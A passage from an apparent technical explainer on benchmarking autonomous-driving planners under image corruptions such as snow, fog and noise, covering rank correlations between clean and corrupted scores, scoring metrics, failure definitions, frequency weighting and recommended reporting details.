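Hu and colleagues chose their transformations more systematically. They compared 50 image transformations with a checklist of computer vision hazards and kept the 45 that could plausibly cause one. They then dropped those whose strength can't vary continuously, which left 31, and tested one transformation for each hazard. This prevents five similar kinds of noise from counting five times, but the researchers still had to choose which transformation represented each hazard.

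### Models that change places

Corruptions also change the order of models. In an appendix on the validity of their corruption suite, Fu and colleagues ranked 11 planners by their scores on clean images and again under each corruption. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

With 11 planners, there are 55 pairs. In snow, 17 of them reversed, so τ = (38 − 17) / 55 = 0.38.

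| Corruption | Rank correlation with clean scores | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.85 | 4 |
| Overexposure | 0.85 | 4 |
| Dimming | 0.82 | 5 |
| Motion blur | 0.82 | 5 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 6 |
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 8 |
| Fog | 0.64 | 10 |
| Rain | 0.60 | 11 |
| Snow | 0.38 | 17 |

If snow lowered every planner's score by the same number of points, no pair of planners would reverse order. A low correlation therefore means that the harm from snow depends on the planner. AutoVLA fell from sixth place to last, while OneVL rose from seventh to second. Nine of the 17 reversals involve AutoVLA or WAM-Flow falling behind a planner with a lower clean score. Without these two planners, the correlation in snow would be 0.56, still lower than for any other corruption with all planners included.

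Some of the reversals are small. OneVL beat the next planner in snow by 0.11 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Fu and colleagues take the reordering as evidence that their suite measures something that clean scores don't. That is reasonable, but an unrealistic snow filter could also reorder planners, so the result doesn't show that the suite predicts behaviour in real snow.

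*Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) found a much closer link between clean accuracy and robustness in eight camera-only models that map the lane lines and road edges around the car. Models that were more accurate on clean images generally also did better on corrupted ones, although the best kept only 56.6% of its clean performance on average. Snow was the worst corruption. The planners may differ because five of the best had clean scores within one point of each other, so a modest difference in how much they lost under corruption was enough to reverse their order.

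The ranking of corruptions also depends on which models are tested. Across the seven planners in the main comparison, dimming lowers scores by an average of 2.2 points and motion blur by 1.9, but the median drops are 0.8 for dimming and 1.8 for motion blur. The order differs only because of AutoVLA, which lost 9 points under dimming.

### Points, percentages and thresholds

Researchers report losses either in points or as a share of the clean score. Both measures rank corruptions in the same order for a single model, but they can give different results when several models are compared. Under heavy noise in the CARLA simulator, for example, SimLingo lost more points than DriveTransformer (20 versus 17) but a smaller share of its clean score (23% versus 30%).

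A model that loses fewer points on bad images does not necessarily drive better on them. Before reinforcement learning, NoRD lost 3.4 points in snow and ReCogDrive-8B lost 5.8, but ReCogDrive-8B still scored higher in snow, at 85.1 compared with 73.2 for NoRD. The score in snow matters more to a buyer, while a researcher studying the effect of snow needs the loss.

Changing the scoring formula can reorder planners more than any corruption does. A newer version of the NAVSIM score, EPDMS, adds terms such as how consistent a planner's successive plans are. Fu and colleagues calculated it for the same 11 planners on clean images. Switching from the older score to EPDMS reverses the order of 36 of the 55 pairs of planners, more than twice as many as snow does. DriveBase, which the team built, falls from first place to ninth, and OneVL rises from seventh to first. Most planners trained by reinforcement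 learning to maximise the older score had become less consistent from one plan to the next. The team reports EPDMS only for clean images, so it is unknown whether snow would still be the most harmful corruption under it.

In closed-loop tests, the ranking also depends on the definition of failure. If timeouts count, translation caused the most failures in Udacity, 40 in 50 drives. If only lane departures count, false colour is worst with 38, followed by snow with 35 and translation with 29.

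A failure threshold can also be too lenient to separate mild perturbations. In Donkey Car, ten of the 33 perturbations caused at most one failure each, so the success rate can't rank them. The car's jitter still varied, from 4.8% with JPEG compression to 9.4% with Gaussian noise.

### How often a condition occurs

An average over equally weighted corruptions treats a rare fault as if it were as common as rain. When Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness, they included the real-world frequency of each corruption, but their mCE gives all 15 the same weight. For driving, the weighted sum would be

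expected failure rate = Σ P(c, s) · F(c, s)

where P(c, s) is the share of drives with condition c at severity s, and F(c, s) is the failure rate in that condition. For example, suppose one drive in 200 has snow like the filter's, and one in 20,000 has a colour fault like false colour. With the Udacity failure rates of 70% and 76%, snow would cause failures in 0.35% of all drives and the colour fault in 0.004%. False colour ranks slightly higher in the simulator, but snow would cause about 90 times as many failures.

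Frequency has to include how long a condition lasts, because a misaligned camera affects every drive until somebody repairs it, while a snow shower soon passes. Weighting by frequency shouldn't decide every design question, because a rare fault that gives no warning may need a safeguard even if it adds little to the weighted total.

### What a comparable study reports

Another team can check or recalculate a ranking only if the study publishes enough detail. It should give:

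- the exact setting for every severity level, in physical units where they exist
- the score of every model on clean images and at every level, before any averaging
- the members of each perturbation family, and everything a validity filter removed
- the definition of failure, with lane departures, collisions and timeouts counted separately
- the reference model's own errors, if the scores are normalised
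- the number of images or drives, and how much the results vary between repeated runs
- whether the models had trained on similar perturbations

Some studies already do part of this. Aher stores the settings for each clip, and Lambertenghi and colleagues published their full logs because averages could hide effects at particular severity levels. Fu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole drives, which avoids treating neighbouring scenes as independent.

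A severity level also leaves out how long the damage lasts and where it falls in the image. Position made the difference for AutoVLA in Guo and Song's dirt tests. Two studies of "level 3 dirt" could therefore produce different results because only one placed the dirt over the sky.

PerturbationDrive can search for the weakest perturbation that makes a system fail. This threshold is most informative when reported in physical units. If a car first leaves its lane when visibility drops to 120 metres, or when the camera turns by one degree, an engineer can compare that figure with weather records or repair data without using severity levels.
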